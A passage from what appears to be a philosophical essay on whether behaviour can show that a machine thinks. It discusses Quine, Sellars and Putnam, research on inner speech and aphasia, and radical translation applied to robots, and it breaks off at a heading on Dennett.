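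Quine also compared mental states to diseases. A doctor can diagnose a disease from its signs before anybody has found the germ, and relies heavily on what the patient says, as we do with mental states. But doctors have sometimes diagnosed a disease that turned out not to exist, such as the vapours, whose symptoms had no single cause. Quine suspected that some of our talk about beliefs is like this. For example, someone may be disposed to say "Yes" whenever you ask whether the author of the *Iliad* was blind. That disposition is a real state of the nervous system, but it isn't the belief, since people say things they don't believe and keep quiet about things they do. Quine couldn't see what else would separate those who believe it from everybody else.

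Verhaegh, in *Mental States are Like Diseases*, uses these lectures to work out what kind of behaviourist Quine was. Some behaviourists held that statements about the mind can be translated into statements about what anyone can observe. Carl Hempel, for example, once claimed that "Paul has a toothache" is short for a list of test results: Paul weeps, he says "I have a toothache" when someone asks what is wrong, and he has a decayed tooth with an exposed pulp. Quine rejected such translations because he thought that single statements rarely have test results of their own. We test them in groups, and this is as true of physics as of psychology. (Hempel himself had given up the strict version by 1947.)

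Quine's friend B. F. Skinner avoided appealing to mental states for a different reason. He thought they explained nothing. If we say a man stole a loaf because he was hungry, we still have to find out what outside conditions made him hungry, and Skinner thought those conditions would explain the theft by themselves. Quine had some sympathy with this view, but he looked for the deepest explanation in the nervous system rather than in a history of rewards.

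Quine ranked explanations by depth, a ranking Verhaegh traces to the 1975 paper. Mental explanation, such as "she paused because she was carrying the 6", is the shallowest. Physiology is the deepest, and might someday explain both the pause and the carrying. Behaviour comes in between, and is useful because it specifies what we want physiology to explain and has some regularities of its own. Quine thought we have to settle for the behavioural level when we describe language.

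This is why Quine is a behaviourist about evidence and not about the nature of mind, because a symptom of thinking can't be what thinking consists in. Scholars disagree about whether "behaviourist" is still the right word. Kumar, in *On Quine's Philosophy of Mind* (2022), calls Quine's theory of mind non-behaviouristic even though dispositions are central to it, while *Against Mystery* (1993), a doctoral dissertation, treats his behaviourism about psychology as a placeholder for future physiology. Quine called his own behaviourism "pretty moderate", and admitted in a 1989 letter that perhaps he had never qualified as a behaviourist.

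I would add two qualifications. First, Quine didn't think that behaviour would always be our only public evidence, because neurologists can study the nerves directly. But they need behaviour to interpret what they find. A neurologist who wants to know which pattern of firing is the thought of 340 has to begin with people who say "340". Second, Quine's view of language was stricter than his view of the mind. In a passage reproduced in Decock's *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics* (2010), he wrote that a psychologist may choose whether to be a behaviourist but that "in linguistics one has no choice." He held that there is nothing more to the meaning of words than what people can gather from each other's behaviour in circumstances they can all observe.

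Quine can agree with the critic that behaviour doesn't guarantee thought, because symptoms never guarantee a disease. He can even agree that people have an inner language, if it turns out to be a state of nerves, but he doesn't have to accept that behaviour is therefore no guide to it. He would probably also have asked what the critic means by "thinking". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded the notion of thought as badly in need of clarification, so the argument can hardly start from a premise about where all thinking takes place.

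### A machine with no nerves

Quine's account has an obvious difficulty with machines. If mental states are states of nerves, it seems to follow that a machine, which has no nerves, has no mental states even if it behaves exactly like a person. Quine tests whether a supposed mental state is physically genuine by asking whether someone could in principle specify it in physiological terms, and computers have no physiology.

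I don't think Quine has to accept this. The creatures he was discussing all had nerves, so he had no reason to choose his words with machines in mind. Elsewhere he treated anatomical differences as unimportant. In a passage from *Word and Object* that Kemp quotes, he compares people who grow up speaking the same language to bushes trimmed into the shape of identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside the same outward shape. In another passage, quoted by Verhaegh, he says of animals in mazes that "Running the maze is the thing", no matter which muscles the animal flexes or which neurons fire. A psychologist who attended to those details would miss the generalisations. A robot that learned to run the maze could come under the same generalisations as a rat.

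Quine also thought that a mental phrase such as "thinking about Vienna" may group together different kinds of physical events. Each thought about Vienna is a bodily event, but he doubted that any one neural mechanism is present in all and only the people thinking about Vienna. If those people needn't share a mechanism, it is hard to insist that a machine must share one with them. Kumar links this view to Putnam's objection that creatures with different physical make-ups could be in the same mental state.

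But his two comparisons give different answers here. Salt and sugar both dissolve, even though salt breaks up into ions and sugar into whole molecules. If thinking is like solubility, a machine and a person can both think by different means. However, two patients with the same fever and rash may have different diseases if different germs are responsible. If thinking is like a disease, finding that a machine works quite differently from a person would be a reason to stop saying that it thinks.

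As far as I know, Quine didn't choose between these comparisons, because he used both to make the same point about people. His praise for computers in the 1994 interview fits the solubility comparison better, since it was based on their output, but he offered no criterion of thinking. So he can allow that a machine without nerves thinks, but this doesn't follow from his account of mental states.

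Quine can give a firmer answer about language, because he thought that our mental life "between checkpoints" has no bearing on whether we have mastered one. A checkpoint is an occasion when others can judge our words in light of a situation we share. A machine that passed every checkpoint would therefore have mastered English, whatever was or wasn't going on inside it. This standard is higher than it may appear, because many checkpoints are like agreeing that it is raining when it is, and a machine that can only exchange typed messages never reaches most of these. The right test of language by this standard is closer to Harnad's T3, in which the machine has a body and uses words among the things they are about.

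### Sellars's story about Jones

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars took a position between Watson's and the critic's. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he imagined ancestors of ours who can talk about public objects and each other's speech but have no words for thoughts. They notice that people sometimes behave intelligently while saying nothing, much as the woman does when she writes "408" after half a minute of silence. To explain this, a genius called Jones proposes the theory that intelligent behaviour is the last stage of a process that starts with inner episodes he calls thoughts, which are in some ways like spoken sentences.

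Jones posits thoughts as physicists posited molecules, to explain what they could observe by something they couldn't. He compares thoughts to speech, but says they involve no hidden tongue and no sound. He then teaches his neighbours to apply the theory. At first they work out what they are thinking from their own behaviour, as an onlooker would. With practice they learn to report their thoughts without observing themselves first.

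Sellars offered the story as a myth, not as history, to show that thoughts can be real inner episodes and that each person can have special access to their own, even though the concept of a thought comes from public speech and is supported by public behaviour. The story also answers Putnam's complaint that people use mental words to report how they feel and not just to theorise. On Sellars's account, people can come to use the same word for both.

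Verhaegh quotes a 1980 comment on Sellars in which Quine came close to agreeing with him. Quine wrote that we can tolerate mental terms, as we tolerate "electron spin", if they make our whole theory simpler and more coherent. He called them "hidden variables". But he was more doubtful than Sellars that they meet this condition. He thought that they are indispensable in daily life and the social sciences, but that a final description of the world could do without them.

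Sellars supports the critic less than one might expect. Jones uses speech as a model for thoughts, so thoughts can resemble speech without being made of it. Similarly, a physicist who pictures gas molecules as tiny billiard balls needn't think they are red or white. A being with no inner language in Fodor's sense could therefore have thoughts that are like language in some ways, for instance in that one can follow from another or contradict it. If Jones met a machine that behaved just like his neighbours, he would have the same reason to attribute thoughts to it as to them. He might revise this theory, like any other, after looking inside the machine, but only if he found something there that explained the behaviour better.

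### Thoughts that never show

In "Brains and Behavior" (1963), Putnam imagined people who seem to pose a problem for any view that connects the mind closely with behaviour. His "super-spartans" are a community who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or groan. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, and will say so if you ask, but always in a pleasant, even voice. After a very long time, their children are born already sharing the adults' language and values, so even the children don't cry. Putnam then imagined people who won't even admit to being in pain, and who pretend not to know what the word means. Nothing they say or do shows their pain, yet it seems coherent to suppose that they have it.

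Putnam attacks the view that talk about pain is really talk about behaviour, and I think he succeeds. One can object that these people must still be disposed to show pain under some conditions, for example if they lost their beliefs about how to behave. But to describe those conditions we have to mention what they believe and want, so we haven't replaced talk about the mind with talk about behaviour.

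We can adapt the example to thinking by imagining people who multiply large numbers in their heads all day without ever showing it. They don't answer arithmetical questions or write anything down, and their calculations don't influence what they buy or build. Quine can accept that such people are possible, since he allows for mental states that never affect behaviour. Their calculations would be states of nerves without symptoms, like an infection in a carrier who never falls ill. Putnam used the comparison with diseases first, as Verhaegh points out, and Quine never credited him for it.

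The harder question for Quine is how anyone could find out about the sums. Putnam supposed that scientists might decode the brain waves of his silent sufferers. They could do that if they had already studied people who do show pain and knew which waves go with it. The same would be true of the secret arithmetic. So we could identify thoughts that these people conceal from everybody they meet, but only because other people don't conceal theirs. If no creature anywhere had ever shown a thought, Quine would say there could be no public word for one, though it doesn't follow that there would be no thoughts.

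Putnam's people don't help the critic much, because they have mental states without the behaviour, and the argument from inner language needs a being with the behaviour but without the mental states. Such an example is easy to find for pain, since a good actor can writhe convincingly and feel fine. It is much harder to fake arithmetic. If someone asks for 17 times 24, then 19 times 23, and so on, an actor who doesn't do the arithmetic will soon give a wrong answer. Anything that keeps giving the right answers to new questions must get them from somewhere, perhaps from a hidden accomplice or a store of answers prepared in advance, which is why Block's machine is a better example for the critic than any actor. But the critic can't suppose that the machine only pretends to do arithmetic and is right every time.

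### Other people

If the argument from inner language were sound, it would also apply to other people. I can't observe an inner language in the woman who multiplied 17 by 24, only her behaviour, including what she tells me about talking to herself. So, by Turing's argument from parity, if behaviour cannot establish that a machine thinks, it cannot establish that she does either. Nearly everyone agrees that we know other people think, so something in the argument must be wrong, most likely the assumption that evidence must guarantee its conclusion.

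Quine's account of how we learn mental words strengthens this reply. He asked how anyone learned to call their anxieties "anxieties". Somebody else must have seen the child's anxious expression, or the threatening situation, and supplied the word. The child then uses the word for other states that feel similar, including some that don't show. Presumably we learn to talk about thinking in much the same way. A parent watches a child count on her fingers and mutter, later sees her pause in silence and give the right answer, and says that she worked it out in her head. If behaviour were no guide to thinking, the parent would have had no grounds for saying so, and the child couldn't have learned what the words mean.

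A critic may again reply that other people share our kind of body and history. If I do sums in an inner language, I can fairly guess that the woman does too, but I have no such reason to guess this about a machine built on different principles. Quine is badly placed to dismiss this reply, because he relied on something like it himself. He wondered why people who learn a word from a few examples go on to apply it to the same new cases, when nobody can compare their private impressions of similarity. He called this a pre-established harmony, and thought it was mainly due to "anatomical similarity". In later work, as Kemp explains, he credited natural selection, which has shaped us all to notice rabbits and ignore random patches of sky. People therefore have grounds for expecting other people to be like them inside that don't apply to machines.

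So the critic can avoid doubting that the neighbours think, but only by giving up the original argument and claiming instead that behaviour is good evidence of thought in a creature built like us and weaker evidence in anything else. I find that much more believable. It is also a claim about how strong the evidence is, and the critic would have to revise it if machines built in many different ways all turned out to need something like our inner processes to behave as we do.

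The new claim also depends on how much of our confidence that other people think comes from anatomy. Aristotle credited other people with thought even though he believed the brain was for cooling the blood, but he could see that they had bodies like his own. If one of Harnad's man-made friends turned out to have silicon instead of neurons, most people would want to know how the silicon worked before deciding that the friend had never done a sum, and the argument from inner language gives them no reason to decide sooner.

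## People who think without inner speech

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes thinking as a conversation the soul has with itself. If all thinking were like that, and the conversation had to be in a natural language such as Greek or English, people who rarely talk to themselves would rarely think, and people who lost their language would stop thinking. Psychologists can test both predictions, so there is evidence about whether thinking requires "inner language" in the sense of inner speech.

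### Adults who report little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) began with 1,037 people who had answered a questionnaire about the form their thoughts take. One item asked whether they think about problems by having a conversation with themselves. From the high and low scorers, the researchers recruited 47 adults who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little, and gave them all four tasks:

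- Read five words one at a time, then type them in order.
- Look at two pictures and judge whether their names rhyme.
- Add 3 to one number, subtract 3 from the next, and keep alternating, sometimes with no cue on the screen.
- Judge whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs are identical. People are usually slower to tell two different dogs apart than to tell a dog from a cat, perhaps because both dogs bring the same word to mind.

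| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated words recalled in order, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Similar-sounding words recalled in order, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Rhymes with similar spelling ("sock", "clock") | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes with different spelling ("drawer", "door") | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Alternating sums without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Cat and dog silhouettes | 95.6% | 95.5% |

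Only the differences in memory and rhyming were statistically significant, and they disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during those tasks. People with little inner speech may also have had other ways of keeping track of the sums. According to the University of Copenhagen (2024), some participants tapped with the index finger for one kind of task and the middle finger for the other.

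These differences are small. The group with less inner speech remembered half a word less from a list, which is not a sign of thinking less. If people could think only in inner speech, that group should have struggled with everything, but they did arithmetic about as well as the other group.

A critic can reply that many people in Nedergaard and Lupyan's low group reported having some inner speech, even though the two proposed the name "anendophasia" for a lack of it. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, objected that neither this study nor earlier evidence shows that anybody lacks inner speech completely, which seems right. The study was also small and could detect only fairly large differences, so the groups may differ slightly on the other two tasks as well. Still, if thinking and inner speech were the same thing, people with much less inner speech should think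 much less, and the study shows no sign of that.

### Sampling thoughts with a beeper

The questionnaire also relied on people knowing what usually goes on in their own minds. In Scientific American's *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice Streaming through Their Head*, the psychologist Charles Fernyhough warns that most people aren't very good at reflecting on their inner experience when they first try. The rhyming scores suggest the answers reflected some real difference, but Nedergaard and Lupyan couldn't tell whether people who scored low on the questionnaire talked to themselves less or just noticed it less.

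Russell Hurlburt, an American psychologist, developed a method called descriptive experience sampling to avoid relying on people's generalisations about themselves. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer later helps them describe it. Heavey and colleagues, who worked with Hurlburt, concede in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* that the beep disturbs the experience they want to capture.

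Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) used the beeper to sample ten moments from each of 30 college students. Inner speech occurred in about a quarter of the moments, though its frequency varied widely between students. In their review *Inner Speech*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) report that this method usually finds inner speech in 20–25 per cent of samples. An early study that used questionnaires had found it in about three quarters.

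The low figure doesn't show that people often think without inner speech, because at many of the other moments they may not have been thinking at all, but just enjoying the sun, for example. A more relevant finding is that about 22 per cent of samples included what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, in which a person has a definite thought but isn't aware of any words, images or other symbols. One participant was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, but no words or pictures of either went through her mind.

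Nedergaard and Lupyan mention one possible explanation, that unsymbolized thinking is inner speech without the conscious sound. If so, people could have inner speech without being aware of it. But critics who say this give up the most natural reason to believe that we think in inner speech, which is that we notice ourselves doing it.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust each method. Hurlburt and colleagues compared the beeper with two questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires exaggerate how often people talk to themselves. Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, disputed this. One of the questionnaires asks how often people talk to themselves in particular situations, while the beeper samples moments at random, so it's not obvious that the numbers should agree.

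Both sides in the dispute about anendophasia cited results from the beeper. Hurlburt (2026) responded in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* that anendophasia is something people experience, not a theoretical construct. His distinction between fidelity and validity matters because a questionnaire score might predict how well people rhyme but still misdescribe what goes through their minds.

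### Reasoning after a stroke

People with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, provide evidence that doesn't depend on introspection. In severe cases they can neither produce nor understand ordinary sentences. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of research and concludes that every kind of thinking researchers have tested is possible without language. The examples include arithmetic, logic, planning, and working out what somebody else believes.

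Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men in their fifties with severe aphasia, one of them a former professor with advanced mathematical training. The researchers gave them sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and asked them to choose between a picture of that event and one with the roles reversed. None of the men did better than guessing, which would give about 50 right answers out of 100. They scored 49, 32 and 38 when they heard the sentences, and 42, 43 and 49 when they read them.

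Yet they could do subtractions that also depend on order, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. They solved problems with brackets inside brackets. When asked for a number between 1 and 2, they could keep giving bigger ones that were still below 2. So they could handle structure in arithmetic that they could no longer handle in sentences.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two people with severe aphasia on logic. In one task, they had to find the hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another (for instance, 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7). In the other, they chose the missing piece of a geometric pattern, and scored 26 and 25 out of 30. The patients did as well as a control group and could convey some of the rules with gestures or a sketch, according to *Separating logic and language*, an account from MIT's McGovern Institute, where some of the researchers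 work.

The same team also scanned healthy adults, about 20 for each task. They located each person's language areas by finding the parts of the brain that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Those areas showed little or no response to reasoning. One task used syllogisms, which people have to read, so the researchers compared hard syllogisms with easy ones in similar words. The hard ones required more reasoning but did not make the language areas noticeably more active.

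Brain scans alone can't settle whether a task requires language, because a brain area may be active during a task without being necessary for it. Ivanova and colleagues (2021) report an example in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. Healthy people's language areas responded when they judged pictures of events, but two people with severe aphasia made the same judgements just as well.

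The McGovern Institute's *Can we think without language* (2019) mentions that some people with global aphasia, the most severe kind, play chess in their spare time. It also describes the composer Vissarion Shebalin, who went on writing music after a stroke. Neither example is a controlled test, so both are weaker evidence than the arithmetic.

### Patients who reason badly

Other studies have found that aphasia and poor reasoning go together. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, analysed the records of 60 people with strokes in the left half of the brain, 37 of whom had aphasia. One task was to arrange pictures to tell a story. People with aphasia averaged 35 per cent and the others 61 per cent. In another group of 81 stroke patients, those with the worst comprehension and most disordered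 speech did particularly badly at sorting cards by a rule that the examiner kept changing without warning.

Baldo and colleagues concluded that language supports complex reasoning, perhaps because inner speech helps people keep track of a problem. This may well be true, but inner speech could help people reason without being necessary for it, so it doesn't follow that all thinking takes place in inner speech.

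Even the weaker claim is hard to establish from these patients. On average, the people with aphasia had lost more than four times as much brain tissue as the others. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but adjusting for the amount of damage may not account for which other abilities it affected. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that areas for language and reasoning lie close together, so one stroke can easily harm both. The individual scores also make the pattern look less specific to reasoning. Of the 37 people with aphasia, five were clearly impaired at the story task, but seven were clearly impaired at finding what was missing from a drawing, a task Baldo and colleagues had chosen because it needs less reasoning.

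Arithmetic is sometimes impaired along with language. In *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026), some participants did well at counting and at reading and writing numbers, but two had severe difficulties. The review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2026) describes a study that compared 14 people who had a form of aphasia that worsens over time with 28 healthy people. Calculation was the most impaired number skill. The groups still differed in overall number skill after the researchers controlled for language, so language loss probably wasn't the only cause.

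These averages matter less than the exceptions when testing the claim that all thinking requires language. One person who has lost language and can still reason is enough to refute it, however many others have lost both. This matters because the evidence about severe aphasia comes largely from a few patients. For example, a man identified as S.A. took part in the arithmetic study at 57, later in the study of event pictures, and in the logic study at 78.

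### What the patients may still have had

The exceptions refute the claim only if these patients had no inner speech, and aphasia doesn't guarantee that. In the pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* (2024), most participants said they used inner speech often. One who reported it less often sometimes saw words in his head, as if on a teleprompter. Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues found in *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* (2015) that their patients had great trouble judging rhymes silently. So people with aphasia may feel that they have plenty of inner speech but be unable to do much with it.

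The men in the arithmetic study matched at least 57 of 66 words to the right pictures, so they may still have had single words in their heads. But someone who can't tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man" is unlikely to be reasoning in silent sentences. To save the premise, a critic would have to say that single words are enough for algebra, and most people who believe that we think in language mean more than single words.

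A harder objection to answer is that these patients had decades of language before their strokes. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted that the arithmetic study can't rule out that people need language to learn mathematics. People might need language to acquire an ability but not to use it afterwards. Kean and colleagues likewise say that their results don't address how children learn to reason.

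Fedorenko and colleagues report that deaf children whose parents don't sign, and who grow up with little or no access to language, can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Baldo and colleagues describe a deaf woman, known as Chelsea, who first encountered language at 32, when she got hearing aids. She did well on several tests of visual and spatial skill but badly on tests that required more reasoning. Her results fit the idea that language helps people learn to reason, but she had also missed most of what other people learn by being told. Although she had difficulty with complex reasoning, nothing in her results suggests that she didn't think.

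### A code that nobody hears

None of this is evidence against a language of thought. Fodor's inner code isn't English, nobody is supposed to hear it, and a stroke that destroys a person's English needn't damage it, so he would have expected these results. Kean and colleagues suggest that logical reasoning may use a language of thought with its own format. But the patients' success doesn't show that such a code exists. Fedorenko and colleagues leave open whether thinking relies on symbols, on patterns of activity in networks without symbols, or on both.

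Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, rejects the Nature review's conclusion and holds that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. A defender could say that people with aphasia still have the inner system that creates thoughts and have lost only the ability to connect it to words. The studies don't rule this out, but such a system is closer to Fodor's code than to the voice people use to rehearse an argument with their boss.

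The evidence also bears on the critic's suggestion that we can guess how other people think because they are built like us. Nedergaard and Lupyan found that the more inner speech people had, the more common they thought it was in others. People seem to generalise from their own case, and they can be wrong even about someone who has the same kind of brain and grew up speaking the same language.

Such differences are easy to miss in conversation. If a judge quizzed two people on awkward rhymes, and one got 84 per cent right and the other 78, it would take hundreds of questions to tell them apart reliably. So the critic is nearly right that two beings could behave alike when only one of them has inner speech. But the judge would have no reason to conclude that the person with less inner speech wasn't thinking. A machine that lacks an inner voice, or the hidden reasoning text that some language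 models produce, shouldn't fail for that reason alone either.

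## The translator and the stranger

Two people can talk for years without finding out that one of them has an inner voice and the other doesn't. Quine wanted to know how much of meaning other people can observe, so he imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language. The linguist has no dictionary or interpreter, can't look inside anyone's head, and has to work from what the speakers do and what is going on around them. Anyone who wonders whether a machine means what it says is in much the same position.

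### A rabbit runs past

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) called this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. In a 1992 conversation, which appears in Tomida (1993), *Interview Between W. V. Quine and Yasuhiko Tomida*, Quine said the guess comes from what he called empathy. The linguist sees which way the speaker is looking, imagines standing in the same place, and thinks, "I would say 'rabbit'."

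The linguist then has to test the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in one situation after another and seeing whether the speaker agrees. Listening isn't enough. Suppose the language has words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit". When a white rabbit goes by, the speaker will probably use only one of them, so a linguist who just listens may never learn that the other two would also have been correct.

Quine supposed that the speakers answer such questions with either "Evet" or "Yok", and the linguist has to work out which one means "yes". Gestures are no help, since their meanings vary from place to place. The linguist can repeat a speaker's own remarks back to them, and whichever word this usually produces is probably "yes", because people tend to agree with what they have just said. The linguist can also answer the speaker's remarks with each word in turn and see which one the speaker takes more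 calmly.

The linguist can now predict that the speaker will say yes to "Gavagai?" in just the situations where the linguist would say yes to "Rabbit?". A good stuffed rabbit doesn't upset the prediction, because it should fool them both. A rustle in the grass might, because the speaker may say yes after seeing rabbits there an hour ago, while the linguist, who didn't see them, would say no. The linguist also has to check that the rabbit prompts the answer. If "Gavagai?" really meant "Is somebody away tracking a giraffe?", the speaker might say yes all day, with or without rabbits. So it helps to ask just before a rabbit appears and again just after. If the answer changes from no to yes, the sight of the rabbit probably changed it.

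### Where the evidence runs out

These tests can give the linguist a good translation of "Gavagai" as a whole remark. But nobody can learn a language one remark at a time, so the linguist has to divide remarks into words and guess what each word contributes. Quine thought that behaviour does not determine a single correct way to do this.

The word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or to attached parts of rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also stages and parts of one, so the speaker would give the same yes and no answers whichever the word applied to. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part.

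Asking whether this gavagai is the same one as before doesn't settle the matter, even though a rabbit lasts and a stage doesn't, because the word for "same" can also be translated in more than one way. Suppose the linguist has decided that "plok" (a word invented for this example) means "is the same as". The linguist points to a rabbit, waits a minute, points to it again, and asks whether this gavagai plok that one. The speaker says yes, which would rule out stages if that translation were right. But a rival linguist could translate "plok" as "is a stage of the same animal as", and then yes would be the right answer about stages too. If the linguists then ask how many gavagais there are, they can adjust their translations of the number words in a similar way.

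Quine also made a stronger claim, about whole sentences, known as the indeterminacy of translation. Two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet translate many sentences in ways that nobody would regard as equivalent. He told Tomida that a good manual is one that gives "smooth dialogue and successful negotiation", and that two manuals can be equally good at this and still conflict. If someone alternated between them from one sentence to the next, the result would be incoherent. Quine thought that there is no fact for either manual to be right about, not just that we can't tell which one is right.

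The claim about words is much better supported than the claim about sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general method for changing what words refer to, which pairs each physical object with everything in space and time except that object and then adjusts the descriptions to match. "Rabbit" would then refer to everything outside a given rabbit, but people would use each whole sentence as before. There is no such method for giving whole sentences different meanings, and in some late works Quine called the claim about sentences a conjecture. A translation manual has to preserve the links between sentences, so that people who accept one are still likely to accept another, as well as the links from sentences to rabbits and rain. These requirements may leave little room for a rival manual.

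Quine's most persuasive case is a sentence like "Neutrinos lack mass". Someone translating it for people with no physics would need to invent words or extend the meanings of old ones. Two translators could plausibly do this differently and equally well.

Even a true bilingual need not know the right translations. Quine accepted that a bilingual has some way of matching the two languages, somewhere in that person's nerves. But another bilingual could match them differently and still speak each language in exactly the same way, except when translating. So a neurologist who examined one bilingual's brain would learn how that person translates, but not which translation is correct.

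This is bad news for anyone who hopes that an inner language will settle what a speaker means. If scientists found a code in the brain, they would have another unknown language to translate. (Searle objected that each of us knows from our own case that we mean rabbits and not rabbit stages.)

### Charity

Suppose the linguist's draft dictionary translates something the villagers calmly tell each other as "It is raining and it isn't." Quine thought it wiser to suspect the dictionary than to conclude that the villagers don't mind contradicting themselves. He wrote that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". The philosopher Neil Wilson had already called a similar rule the "principle of charity", and Quine referred to it.

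People also apply the rule in their own language. If we ask a friend whether she enjoyed the party and she says "Yes and no", we assume that she enjoyed it in one way and not in another. Taken word for word, the Spanish sentence "No hay nada" seems to mean that there isn't nothing. It is more sensible to treat "no" and "nada" as two halves of one negative than to conclude that Spaniards think two negatives make a negative.

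With logical words, charity is part of the test for a translation. A word passes Quine's test for "not" if adding it to any short sentence the speaker accepts produces one the speaker rejects, and vice versa. If the villagers accept a short sentence both with and without the word, the word fails the test and the linguist should translate it as something else. A linguist who uses this test therefore can't discover a people who openly accept simple contradictions.

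However, the test allows people to differ a lot in how rational they are. It applies only to short sentences, because speakers get confused by long ones. Once the linguist knows which word means "not", they may find that one villager can follow four negations in a row and another gets lost after two. People can also have strange beliefs. Quine considered a sentence that everyone in a community firmly accepts and that the linguist's manual translates as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". The linguist should keep this translation only if avoiding it would make the manual much more complicated. So a translator has to weigh how sensible the speakers seem against how simple the manual is.

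The linguist therefore can't first find out what the villagers mean and then ask whether they are rational. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, who had read drafts of *Word and Object*, built a theory of mind on this point. As Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he held that anything with a mind must be rational to some degree, because otherwise nobody could interpret it as having beliefs or desires.

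This fits the view that rationality comes in degrees, but it also suggests that there is a minimum. If no manual makes sense of the noises coming from a cave, they may just be wind, and the linguist won't conclude that the cave contains an extremely irrational speaker. The minimum needn't be sharp, since a manual could make sense of a tenth or half of the noises.

Even a charitable translator can't find reason just anywhere. Quine said that there is no telling how much of a translator's success is due to a real similarity of outlook and how much to ingenuity or luck, and he wasn't sure that the question even made sense. But ingenuity has limits. Suppose a machine prints random syllables all day. By evening, a clever linguist could write a dictionary that turns every line into a shrewd remark about the weather, but the same dictionary would turn most of the next morning's lines into nonsense.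 A translation manual has to work on sentences nobody has heard before, using a limited stock of recurring parts. So if a machine's talk makes good sense under a simple manual month after month, some of that sense must come from the machine.

### The same shape over different branches

Quine compared speakers to bushes trimmed into identical elephants. He led up to the comparison by describing two men, one with normal vision and one who couldn't tell red from green by colour alone. Both learned the word "red" from other people, who approved when they used it correctly and corrected them when they didn't. The colour-blind man had to learn to use brightness, shape and setting as clues, so that he would call sunsets red but not grass, and call lobsters red only after they were boiled. Both men became fairly good at identifying red things, but they did it in very different ways.

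Nobody would say that the colour-blind man doesn't speak English, or that he isn't thinking when he picks out the ripe strawberries. The example therefore counts against the claim that two beings must work in the same way inside to share a language. It also shows that whether two people behave alike can depend on how they are tested. The man may choose fruit just as other shoppers do, but an optician can expose the difference in a minute with a plate of coloured dots, which removes the clues he relies on.

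But the image supports the case for machines less than it seems to. Quine's speakers are all human, with human brains and childhoods, so they differ as one bush differs from another. A machine may be more like a plastic elephant, which could have the same shape without being a bush. If speaking a language is a matter of outward behavior, as Quine believed, this difference doesn't matter and a machine can speak one. If thinking is more like being alive, we would need some reason to believe that only thinking things behave that way before we could infer thought from behavior. Quine's image doesn't provide that reason, and he didn't intend it to.

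### A machine in the stranger's place

Suppose the linguist walks into the next valley and meets robots that have cameras and arms and speak another unknown language. A rabbit runs past and one of the robots makes a noise. The linguist can guess at a translation, find the robots' words for yes and no, and test the guess with more rabbits. A year later the linguist might be trading with the robots and arguing with them about the weather. The linguist's translation manual for the robots would then be as good as the one for the villagers, by the standard Quine gave Tomida.

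Starting the translation would be harder, though. The linguist guesses what a villager has noticed by imagining being in the villager's place. A robot's cameras might detect heat and face in every direction at once, so it might be talking about a warm patch of ground, or about a hawk behind the linguist's head. The linguist can check this with a cold stuffed rabbit and a warm stone, but would have many more possibilities to rule out.

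The robots' lack of nerve endings also doesn't exclude them under Quine's later view. In *Word and Object* he compared speakers by the stimulation they receive, which seemed to require each person's nerve endings to correspond to everybody else's. By 1992 he had given this up. He told Tomida that there is no reason to believe in such a correspondence and that it doesn't matter anyway, because a working linguist pays attention to the rabbit and the speaker and never thinks about nerve endings.

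It also makes translation depend more on empathy. Elkatip (1997), in *Synthesising Intersubjectively*, complains that Quine's account of translation relies throughout on empathy, which she considers a vague notion. She quotes a 1990 essay in which Quine said we all have an "uncanny knack" for it. Someone who doubts that machines can think can add that we have reason to trust this knack with other people, who are built like us, but not with robots.

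The critic has a point, because we can empathize with almost anything. Quine noticed that we even project ourselves into a mouse and put into words the belief or wish we imagine it has. He called this "essentially dramatic", like acting a part. An actor can convincingly play someone who never existed, so our finding it easy to imagine being a robot is no evidence that the robot has a point of view. The evidence comes later, from testing the guesses we made through empathy.

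The linguist would also start with different assumptions about villagers and robots. When a villager seems to talk nonsense, the linguist suspects the translation, because people usually mean something by what they say. When a robot does, it may be broken, or it may never have meant anything. So at first the linguist has less reason to be charitable to the robots, but this difference matters less as the record of successful conversations grows. Turing's argument from parity applies here too, since nobody checked the villagers for an inner language before translating what they said.

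### Dennett's intentional stance

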